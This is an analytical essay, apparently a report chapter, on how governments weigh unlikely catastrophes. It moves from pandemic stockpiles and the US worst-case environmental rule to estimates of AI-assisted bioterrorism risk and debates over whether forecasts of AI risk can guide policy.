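Governments knew before 2020 that a pandemic was likely sooner or later. Influenza pandemics had occurred in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, about one every 25 years. Countries had also prepared for one. In 2005, for example, President Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic flu and received most of it.

That effort faded. The federal government handed out tens of millions of protective masks from the national stockpile during the 2009 pandemic and mostly did not replace them. In 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services ran an exercise, Crimson Contagion, that simulated a new flu from China killing 586,000 Americans. It exposed a shortage of equipment and confusion about who was in charge. When COVID-19 arrived a few months later, the stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that the department thought a severe pandemic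 might require. The disease went on to kill more than 1.1 million Americans.

Part of the reason goes back to the anthrax letters. The *New York Times* reported in 2021 that for most of the previous decade the government had spent nearly half of the stockpile's yearly budget on anthrax vaccine. This is the best historical example of displacement, the effect that critics of AI policy fear. The government prepared for a repeat of a rare attack that had killed five people, using money that could have bought masks for a kind of disaster that happens several times a century. Officials might not have bought masks with that money, though, and Congress could have given the stockpile a bigger budget.

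British officials had planned seriously for a pandemic before Covid-19, but the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) acknowledges that the worst case "had been based on influenza". Planners now consider all five routes by which a disease can spread. It would be unfair to expect anyone in 2019 to have predicted a coronavirus, but the outbreaks of SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2012 had already shown that coronaviruses could cause serious epidemics. Officials had considered probability, but then treated the most likely kind of pandemic as the only one. A detailed scenario can mislead planners in this way even if it isn't frightening.

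### Why famous failures cannot give a rate

The underreactions in these cases did far more damage than the overreactions. COVID-19 and Katrina killed more people than any vaccine campaign, and the VaxGen contract cost far less than rebuilding New Orleans. But these cases are famous because of how they turned out, so we cannot tell from them how often officials neglect or exaggerate dangers.

If officials ignore 100 separate dangers, each with a 1% chance of striking in any year, about 10 will strike within ten years, and commissions will investigate those 10. Officials will have neglected the other 90 just as badly, but nobody will have a reason to write about them.

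If officials protected the country perfectly against all 100 for ten years, they would prevent about 10 disasters. But nobody could tell which ones, and a critic could point to 100 programmes with no visible result. Similarly, engineers spent years and huge sums correcting software for the year 2000 computer bug. Very little went wrong on the day, and people still argue about whether the work was necessary.

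Counting scandals therefore misses most neglect, and counting programmes with no visible benefit as overreactions exaggerates how often governments overreact. Publicity can also make neglect more visible than overreaction. A flood leads to an official inquiry, whereas unnecessary spending can continue for years without one, as the anthrax vaccine purchases might have done if the masks had not run out.

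Collecting dozens of cases, as Zeckhauser and Sunstein suggest, would not solve this problem by itself. To find out how often officials err in each direction, researchers would need a list of dangers compiled before the outcomes were known, with the odds as people then understood them. They could then compare the response to each danger with those odds. If many warnings carried a stated chance of about 5%, roughly one in 20 should come true.

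### The worst-case rule

Governments have also tried to control these errors with rules on how officials must treat remote disasters. The United States adopted one in 1978. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, a federal agency must publish an environmental impact statement before it goes ahead with a major project. The Council on Environmental Quality, a body in the president's office, wrote the regulations for these statements. Under section 1502.22, if an agency lacked important information that was too expensive to obtain or beyond the science of the day, it could proceed only after weighing the need for the project against the possible harm. It also had to analyse the worst case and say how likely that outcome was.

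The rule thus required agencies to consider likelihood, on paper. But it applied only when agencies lacked information, and an agency that does not know what a project will do can rarely say how likely the worst outcome is, though it can describe that outcome much more easily.

Courts soon made the rule important. *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* (1989), a law-journal note in favour of the rule, traces the main cases. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), environmentalists challenged plans for a supertanker port in Galveston Bay, a nursery for 98% of the fish caught by the Texas commercial industry. The Army Corps of Engineers argued that the law did not require it to consider a tanker losing its whole cargo in the bay. The court disagreed and said the council had intended exactly this kind of analysis. In another case that year, a court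 stopped the Bureau of Land Management from spraying herbicide on Oregon forests until it had described the worst that the chemicals might do.

Agencies complained about the time, expense and difficulty of meeting the worst-case requirement. The Council on Environmental Quality (1985) worried that the rule was leading judges to push agencies beyond the "rule of reason", under which an impact statement need only discuss what is reasonably useful for the decision. In 1986 the council withdrew the requirement. Agencies still had to evaluate low-probability catastrophes, but only if the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence and was not "based on pure conjecture". According to the Federal Register (2026), this was the only provision the council amended, apart from correcting typographical errors, before it rewrote the regulations in 2020.

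Nicholas Yost, who led the drafting of the original rule, had objected when the council first proposed to reinterpret it. In *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis*, Yost (1983) described the rule as a requirement for "rare but important circumstances", in which an agency wanted to act without knowing the consequences, which could be severe. The law-journal note goes further and claims that the council abandoned the rule because it worked too well. Agencies that wanted to build dams and ski resorts disliked having to publish the damage their projects might cause, because the information could turn the public against them.

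The note does not prove that this was the council's motive, since agencies could have found the rule both embarrassing and wasteful. But both sides agreed that worst cases influenced readers. The rule's supporters thought the public was finally learning about real dangers, while its critics thought remote possibilities were getting in the way of sensible projects. Checking how the projects turned out could have settled some of that disagreement, but the projects that courts delayed had no outcomes to check.

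The note's example is the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that spilled more than ten million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989, while the Supreme Court was considering the rule. Exxon said that tankers had previously made about 9,000 safe trips through the same water. The spill shows that worst cases sometimes happen, but it was chosen as an example after the event, so it has the same flaw as any list of famous failures. It is a better argument for estimating probability, the half of the rule that agencies found hardest. If the chance of a large spill was 1 in 9,000 per trip, the chance of at least one in 9,000 trips was about 63%. A planner who calculated that in 1977 would have had reason to take the danger seriously without a vivid description of dead sea otters.

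The Supreme Court case concerned a proposed ski resort on a mountain above the Methow Valley in Washington State. Opponents feared it would harm a large herd of mule deer. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had ordered the Forest Service to find out more or write a worst-case analysis. It reasoned that the council could not abolish the 1978 rule because the rule only restated what earlier court decisions required.

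In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court held that the National Environmental Policy Act did not require agencies to analyze the worst case. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that earlier decisions had required agencies to describe possible effects despite substantial uncertainty, but not through a worst case. He also accepted the Council on Environmental Quality's reason for replacing its worst-case rule, which was that the rule could distort decisions by overemphasizing highly speculative harms. Arnold and Mauroni now make a similar complaint about AI and biological weapons.

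The 1986 test does not fully settle which error is worse. It sets no minimum probability, so a one-in-a-million catastrophe still counts if the science behind it is sound. It does exclude vivid disasters that nobody can support with evidence, which is a sensible way to rule out fantasies. But it is less helpful for a technology that nobody has built, where most of the evidence is theoretical and people dispute whether a theory counts as credible science or conjecture.

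### Benzene and significant risk

Courts have also demanded probabilities more directly. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, and the agency assumed that no level was safe, so it chose the lowest level industry could achieve. It had not estimated how many workers the change would save.

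In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Stevens again wrote the main opinion, although only a minority of the justices joined it in full. He said that the agency first had to show a "significant" risk, and he used odds to explain the word. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a reasonable person might well see a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol fumes as significant. He did not demand scientific certainty and allowed the agency to make cautious assumptions. Sunstein regards the decision as an early legal remedy for probability neglect, because an agency that ignores the odds may be acting unlawfully.

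OSHA then estimated that a working lifetime of exposure at the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, nearly 100 times the level that Stevens had suggested might be significant. In 1987 it imposed the same limit of 1 part per million. The agency's original decision had been right, and in the seven years between the ruling and the new rule the law still allowed employers to expose workers to ten times as much benzene. This strongly supports Casper and his co-authors, who criticise calls to wait for evidence about AI. But the court had also made the agency produce an estimate that anyone could check, and the second rule was much better justified than the first.

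The benzene test would work badly for catastrophes because Stevens's odds describe the risk to one person. Suppose an engineered pandemic has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million Americans. The expected loss is 1,000 deaths a year, a serious national problem. But each American's chance of dying in it is only about 3 in a million per year, or about 1 in 7,000 over a 45-year career. A regulator who compared that career risk with Stevens's 1 in 1,000 might dismiss the threat, although everyone in the country shares it.

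### The UK's risk register and where it puts AI

Britain's National Risk Register is closer to the advance list of warnings that researchers would need. It is the public version of a classified assessment. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July 2026, covers 95 risks. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each danger, meaning the worst plausible version after they have excluded highly unlikely extremes. They then score its impact and likelihood, each from 1 to 5, and outside experts challenge the results.

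The likelihood bands are under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. They cover the next five years for accidents and natural hazards and the next two for malicious acts, because attackers' plans change faster. A pandemic gets the top impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%, or between 1% and about 6% a year.

This is a good defence against probability neglect, because nobody can enter a frightening scenario without also stating its odds. But the likelihood bands are coarse. In each of the three middle bands, the highest chance is five times the lowest. The bottom band has no lower limit, so a 1-in-1,000 event and a 1-in-1,000,000 event receive the same score. If the estimates in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* applied to Britain, AI would raise the two-year chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from about 0.3% to about 2%. This nearly sevenfold increase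 would move the risk up by only one band. The impact scale is also capped, so a disaster much worse than COVID-19 could score no higher than 5.

AI is not on this grid. The guide classes it as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge that gradually weakens the economy, security or way of life, like climate change or antibiotic resistance. The government assesses chronic risks by a separate method. Officials responsible for other risks must explain how AI affects those risks. The guide's example is cyber attacks, which AI can make faster and easier to launch.

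The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, devotes four pages to AI, covering biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, job losses and the danger that AI will make less skilled attackers more capable. A diagram links AI to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, with a note that frontier AI (the most advanced models) "may be used to design bioweapons". The four pages give no likelihood for any of these risks and do not mention loss of human control. The Cabinet Office's 2026 progress report on resilience likewise singles out cyber attacks, deepfakes, jobs and social trust in its discussion of AI.

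In February 2026, Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, was asked in Parliament whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. He did not promise that it would, but said that the science and technology department has its own AI risk register, which includes them (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

The government therefore has not ignored the possibility, but the public cannot compare it with a pandemic or a power cut on the same chart. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*, published on The Strategist, an Australian security institute's commentary site, gives a 10–20% chance of losing control of an AI system within five years, which would put it in the same likelihood band as a pandemic. The estimate is contestable, and it does not measure how much harm would follow. The House of Lords Library calls both the likelihood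 and the impact uncertain.

Officials may reasonably decline to estimate the probability of something so uncertain, and a slow change in the economy does not fit a grid designed for emergencies. But a sudden loss of control would be an emergency, and the register already includes others that have never happened in Britain. Omitting AI from the grid lets the government avoid publishing a made-up probability. It also leaves officials and voters with no official estimate to react to, so nobody can tell whether their concern would change if the estimate did.

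## How likely an AI-assisted biological attack is

Mauroni and his opponents argue about the danger of an attacker using AI to make a biological weapon. The British government's published analysis of AI gives no figure for this danger. Luca Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, estimated one such danger in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published in 2025. AI companies already test whether their models can answer questions about viruses or help to plan an attack, but the scores don't measure how many people would die. Righetti wanted a way to estimate deaths from those scores.

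Righetti considers only attackers who work alone or in groups of up to five, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, and who make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He leaves out states, larger groups and agents that don't spread from person to person, such as anthrax, so his figures understate the total risk. Hersman and Nelson criticise AI companies for the same narrow focus. Righetti chose it because he thinks a spreading virus could kill far more people than most other weapons, and that AI could make the most difference to lone attackers because they have so little chance of success now.

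### The six inputs

Righetti multiplies six numbers:

expected deaths per year = *A* · *L* · *O* · *R* · *E* · *D*

Here *A* is the number of people who could afford to try, and *L* is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory. *O* is the share of those who would also overcome obstacles outside the laboratory, such as suppliers' checks and the police. *R* is the share who would try in a given year, *E* is the chance that a released virus starts an epidemic, and *D* is the number of deaths if it does.

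He estimates the first four separately for people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else. An arrow in the table marks a value that changes in his main AI scenario. The last row, which is the product of the four above it, gives the chance that someone in the group releases a virus in a given year.

| Input | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
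|---|---|---|---|
| *A*: people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| *L*: could make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| *O*: would overcome other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| *R*: would try, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of a release in a year | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.05% → 1.0% |

The estimate of the number of people has the best evidence behind it. Righetti started from US degree records, adjusted for people with outdated skills or too little money, and scaled the result up to the world.

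His estimate of laboratory success relies much more on judgement. Some of the experts he interviewed thought that even a trained biologist would struggle to reproduce a virus outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could do it with online help. He settled on values between these views. He also allowed for people giving up, expecting about a third of those who put in a month's work to last three months and 8% to last a year. An AI that helped only the most persistent would therefore add few attackers.

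The figures for other obstacles are also judgements, based partly on how often past terrorist plots failed. (Righetti's summary tables label them as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but he uses them as the share who get through.)

The last two inputs are the same for all three groups. Righetti gives a released virus a 20% chance of starting an epidemic. If it does, he expects an average of 2.5 million deaths, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million, based on natural epidemics.

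In the AI scenario, a future system passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it helps 10 more in every 100 science graduates make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. It also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. Righetti leaves *O* in the table unchanged because he assumes that AI's help with planning would roughly offset the lower ability of the extra people who got that far.

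The last row adds up to a 0.8% yearly chance of a release without AI and 5.7% with it. One release in five would start an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.16% without AI and 1.1% with it. Righetti's own figures, 0.15% and 1.0%, differ slightly because he ran many thousands of simulations with inputs drawn from ranges. His figures correspond to an epidemic about every 670 years without AI and about every 100 years with it.

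Nobody can check the lower figure against history, because 50 years without such an epidemic would be likely even if the true figure were several times higher.

### Which assumptions matter most

The first test directly changes only one number in the table, the success rate of science graduates. That change alone would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.16% to about 0.47%, a threefold increase instead of a sevenfold one. The rest of the increase comes from Righetti's further assumptions. He expects such an AI to double the success rate of biologists and to help people without degrees. He also expects people without a biology PhD to be twice as willing to try, because they would know they had a better chance. No laboratory trial can test this last assumption, and without it the final figure would be about 0.7%.

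When an estimate multiplies several factors together, the most important assumption is the one that could be off by the largest multiple. That may well be willingness to try. For biologists, Righetti's range runs from 0.03 to 3 attempts per million people a year, a hundredfold difference. He based his estimates mainly on the few recorded attempts to obtain biological weapons and on rates of other rare crimes, such as plots to assassinate American presidents. He gave little weight to the experts he surveyed, whose answers varied even more, because he thought some of their figures were unreasonably high.

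The public record may also omit most attempts. It includes about eight American incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year really intend to use it, over 30 times the recorded rate. If the record omitted virus attempts to the same degree, the chance of a lone-attacker epidemic would already be nearly 5% a year without AI.

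Righetti also varied his inputs for science graduates alone. Raising their laboratory success rate to 10% left expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their willingness to one in a million left expected deaths below 33,000. Doing both took the figure above 100,000, because the two effects multiply. Mauroni's question about who would want to carry out such an attack therefore matters more as the tools improve.

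The number of deaths per epidemic is about as uncertain. Righetti's scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year by raising the yearly chance of an epidemic by about 0.85 percentage points. That implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, well below the 2.5 million he put into the model. The most likely explanation is that his totals are medians, since he describes his figure of 2,000 deaths a year without AI as the median of his simulations. A few simulations have enormous death tolls, which raise the average far above the median.

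Expected loss is an average, so 12,000 is too low if this explanation is right. Righetti uses the lognormal, a lopsided distribution, for many of his inputs. If his results are also lognormal, his published ranges imply an average about four times the median, or roughly 50,000 extra deaths a year.

The average death toll depends heavily on the worst cases. When Righetti removed epidemics that kill more than 100 million people from most of the sources he used, the average fell from 1–4.5 million deaths to 0.4–1.1 million. Two people could agree about the attackers and AI but still disagree severalfold about the expected loss because one of them thinks the very worst epidemics are unrealistic.

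Righetti also considers an AI that helps attackers find more dangerous viruses. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, mainly because he raises the assumed death toll from 2.5 million to 10 million.

Righetti values each of the 12,000 deaths at about $8.75 million, a figure the American government uses to judge safety measures. That gives roughly $100 billion a year, without counting illness or economic damage. The 12,000 deaths are about one four-hundredth of the yearly deaths from malaria, tuberculosis and HIV/AIDS that Leitenberg cited in 2005. Righetti thinks the risk "demands action, but not overreaction" and recommends targeted safeguards.

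He asked six experts and five superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, to make their own estimates with his model. Casagrande, who took the test tubes to the 2023 briefing, was one of the experts. The median estimate was a rise in the yearly chance from 0.1% to 0.6%, and in deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. The six experts alone gave a smaller increase in deaths, from 5,000 to 7,000.

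This is modest support for Righetti's figures. The reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning first, which probably drew their answers towards his. Even so, they disagreed so much that some of their ranges did not overlap.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots.) Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments.

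Like Righetti, the experts thought AI could make an epidemic several times more likely. The two results are not independent, though, because Righetti helped run the survey (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) and used some of its answers in his own model. The survey also covers more than lone attackers. In a later survey, the institute counted laboratory accidents as human-caused, and AI may have little effect on those. The experts' higher starting figure of 0.3% therefore doesn't mean they were more worried than Righetti about terrorists.

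Most participants had not expected AI to match the best virologists on the test until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Because that condition has been met, the experts' answers, taken literally, now imply a risk of about 1.5% a year. Yet when the institute later asked 77 forecasters a similar question, their median estimate was again 0.3%.

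The people and the wording differed, so this doesn't show that anyone was inconsistent. But forecasters may not accurately predict what they will believe after seeing a test result.

Forecasts also varied widely around the median. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the later survey, in which a quarter of forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. An official could therefore find a qualified forecaster to support almost any level of concern.

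The experts in the first survey also thought safeguards would remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza. It fell to 0.4% if companies also kept their most advanced models from being downloaded and protected them against users' attempts to bypass their safety rules, and if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The danger therefore depends partly on policy, and a low figure in future might mean that the safeguards had worked.

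### Whether AI helps people do the work

These estimates assume that AI could become a good laboratory teacher. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, argued that the evidence did not support popular fears. Their main objection is that getting information is only an early step. An attacker also needs equipment, materials and practical skill, and has to make and release the agent. They knew of no study measuring whether better information from a chatbot made the later steps more likely to succeed.

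They also found the early experiments weak. In one, small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to gather information about pandemic agents, but no comparison group used only the internet. RAND and OpenAI included such a group in their studies, of 45 and 100 people respectively, and neither found that AI made a statistically significant difference. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but did not publish enough detail for anyone to judge the result. Gryphon Scientific, Casagrande's company, worked on all three later studies, so they are not fully independent of one another.

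Peppin and colleagues were also sceptical of specialised biological AI tools, because predictions that look good on a computer often transfer poorly to real experiments. They did not claim that future models would be harmless, and they wanted researchers to study the whole chain of steps leading to an attack and policy to target well-tested threats. Their co-author Stephen Casper has also criticised demands for more evidence before governments act. These positions are compatible, since someone can want better evidence without wanting governments to wait for it.

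Righetti's model addresses part of their complaint because it covers every step from the number of attackers to the number of deaths. But he had to fill several gaps with judgement, and they were asking for measurements.

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, has since measured one of the steps. Hong and colleagues published the results in 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. According to Parry and colleagues, the trial gave 153 novices eight weeks and the materials to attempt basic laboratory tasks, three of which formed the core of the work of reconstructing a virus. The trial randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

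Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. These percentages match 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, a difference of one person. By a rough calculation, the true effect of AI is between a 10-percentage-point decrease and a 7-point increase in the success rate. This is evidence against the 10-point improvement in Righetti's scenario, at least for these models and tasks. But the trial could have missed a smaller benefit, even one that nearly doubled the success rate.

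The trial cannot establish what 2026 models can do, because no participant used one. It also lasted eight weeks, whereas Righetti's test allows three months, and all the participants were novices. By Righetti's figures, biologists with PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI. If AI doubled their chance of success, the total risk would rise by about three-quarters, and a trial with only novices would detect none of that increase.

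Forecasters who had not seen the results expected AI to help much more. Their median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters the most accurate, at 8% and 16%. By contrast, AI mastered the Virology Capabilities Test years before the experts in the earlier survey expected. Together, these errors suggest that experts underestimated how quickly AI would learn to answer questions about laboratory work and overestimated how much those answers would help a beginner do it.

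When 65 of the forecasters learned the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a small change could be reasonable even after a large surprise, because the question included accidents and many forecasters may have expected most of the danger to come from trained people. They did take evidence into account, since they said their estimate would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

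AI models' scores on written tests have continued to improve. Leading models now score far above expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in 2025 that some had exceeded PhD level at solving laboratory problems. But results vary by test, and OpenAI reported in 2026 that its GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on a set of questions about laboratory procedures, below the experts' 54%.

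Developers have meanwhile acted as though the danger might be close. Righetti quotes OpenAI's 2025 warning that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for its Claude Opus 4 model the same year because it could not rule out that the model would give such help. Being unable to rule out a risk is different from thinking it likely. A cautious company might make the same decision at a probability of 1% or 50%, so its announcement is less useful to officials as a forecast than it may seem.

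### Weapons among the other AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the survey of 272 experts that Axios cited, compared weapons with other dangers from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, experts were given a list of 24 AI risks. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once assuming no new precautions and once assuming cost-effective ones.

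One of the 24 categories combines cyberattacks, the development or use of weapons, and mass harm. On average, the experts gave it a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, or 12% with precautions. The figures for dangerous AI capabilities were almost identical. Concentration of power came next, at 18% and 11%. Average severity for the top five risks ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their order means very little.

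The survey offers some support to people who want governments to take weapons seriously, but it has no estimate for biological weapons alone, because its 21% figure also covers computer viruses and autonomous weapons. That figure is about 4.6% a year if spread evenly over five years, more than four times Righetti's figure for lone attackers with AI. The two figures do not conflict, because the survey's category is much broader.

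Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts specialize in AI risk but have no record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. The experts rated only risks in their own areas, where their concern may be highest. The published figures are averages, which a few very high answers can raise.

The lowest estimates are also suspicious. All 24 risks received more than a 5% chance of catastrophe even with precautions, although the list includes problems such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Someone dividing 100 points among five boxes may put a few in the last one just to show that the worst is possible. If so, the method cannot distinguish a 1-in-20 danger from a 1-in-1,000 one, and that difference matters most in an argument about probability neglect.

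The rankings are probably more reliable than the percentages. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other risk, followed by concentration of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. Nearly three-quarters left out weapons and cyberattacks, whereas almost all the AI leaders who spoke to Axios named a killer pathogen as their greatest worry. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how cheaply or effectively each risk could be reduced, so a government could not divide its budget by this ranking alone.

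## What to do when the probability is unknown

Qualified forecasters differ by a factor of 200 or more on the chance of a human-caused epidemic, and their forecasts of human extinction from AI vary just as widely. Officials can't be faulted for ignoring a probability that nobody knows, but they still have to approve or reject safeguards, and even a weak estimate gives them some information.

### The argument against using the forecasts

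Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor begin *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* by arguing that a government that limits people's freedom because of a forecast has to explain the forecast, whereas a tipster can give odds on a horse race without explaining them. The explanation matters especially if the limits burden some people more than others. Their example is a rule against releasing AI models for anyone to download, which would hurt the people and companies that benefit from such models.

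Narayanan and Kapoor then consider how a forecaster might persuade a sceptic. One way is induction, which insurers use when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Their answer might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, thinks induction also works for unusual political events. Greece had never left the euro, but a forecaster could compare a Greek exit with other countries' withdrawals from international agreements. For human extinction caused by AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

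Forecasters can also reason from a theory, as they do with asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should happen. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond. Some forecasters assume that an AI as capable as a person would need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find that assumption much shakier than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't cover loss of control.

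The remaining option is to rely on personal judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change one another's minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter gave figures close to zero. The organisers paid participants for persuading others, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as whether an AI would look for resources in space instead of on Earth.

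Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record is little reason to trust a forecaster's estimates of rare events. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Under a common scoring rule, each would have to make about 100 million forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of scoring better. The same rule gives an infinitely bad score to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that worried people are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting.

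The thought experiment is less damaging than it looks, because it mixes the unlikely events with many ordinary ones that hide the difference. Suppose someone checks only the unlikely events. If the cautious forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 2,000 events whose true chances are spread evenly between zero and 1%, we would expect 20 of them to happen if the forecaster were right, but only about 10 will. Chance would seldom produce so large a gap, so a long enough record of unlikely events could expose a habit of exaggeration. The stronger part of the argument is that such a record still wouldn't show that someone who is good at forecasting elections and wars is also good at forecasting the behaviour of machines that nobody has built.

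Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials know how to use these probability estimates. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%, which bewildered experts. If someone can find a 15% chance of catastrophe reassuring, the estimate does little to inform their decisions.

### Can anyone avoid using a probability?

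Many economists would reply that officials act on a probability whether or not they write one down. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion, and the disaster it guards against would cost $1 trillion. An official who rejects it on grounds of cost is acting as though it would lower the chance of disaster by less than 1 in 1,000. That figure is the break-even probability, the smallest reduction in the chance of a disaster that would make a safeguard worth its cost:

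break-even probability = cost of the safeguard / loss if the disaster happens

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, accepts that we can infer probabilities from people's choices but denies that this makes the probabilities reliable. Someone could infer probabilities from how his two Labradors react to cars and strange noises, but the dogs may still have no idea what the real odds are. In an example he borrows from the social theorist Jon Elster, a political scientist could put a number on the chance that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it.

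Sunstein is right that the implied figure is not evidence about the world, but the official can still ask whether it is defensible. Narayanan and Kapoor think the burden of justifying estimates falls mainly on the people who call for restrictions, because restrictions take away freedom. That seems fair for a ban, but it is a weaker defence for an official who turns down a modest safeguard that restricts hardly anyone.

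A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay questioned their view that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, the reader asked, how can they be confident about what would raise it? Narayanan and Kapoor promise to argue the point in a later essay. Meanwhile, they recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader agreed but thought the policies should also be good enough if the risk is high. A policy can easily meet one condition and fail the other. For example, testing sewage for new viruses is useful whether or not AI is dangerous, but it would be an inadequate response to a 10% chance of extinction.

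### Does the objection apply to biological weapons?

Narayanan and Kapoor, writing about extinction, admit that the lack of comparable past events is a matter of degree. On their scale, an AI-assisted biological attack falls between a car accident and the end of humanity. Unlike extinction, it has a relevant record, including past epidemics and attempts to obtain biological weapons, and researchers can test whether AI helps people do laboratory work. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that biological attacks are extremely rare even though American universities award nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in the biological and biomedical sciences. Narayanan and Kapoor are also more comfortable with forecasts of AI milestones that people can check, and a trial in which AI helps novices make a virus would be one.

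Past attacks are little guide to how many people would try if AI made success more likely, so Righetti had to rely on judgement. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at 1.0%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. The summary on GovAI's web page for the report puts the chance at 0.6%, with about 10,000 extra deaths a year and $120 billion in damage. The difference between 0.6% and 1.0% is small compared with his range.

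Sunstein calls this kind of case bounded uncertainty, in which people can give a rough range for a probability but can't say which value within it is most likely. In what he calls pure uncertainty, they can say nothing about the odds. An official can distrust Righetti's 1.0% without neglecting probability, but may well be neglecting it if they would make the same decision at 0.15% as at 13%, unless the safeguard is so inexpensive or ineffective that the difference doesn't matter.

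### When to plan for the worst

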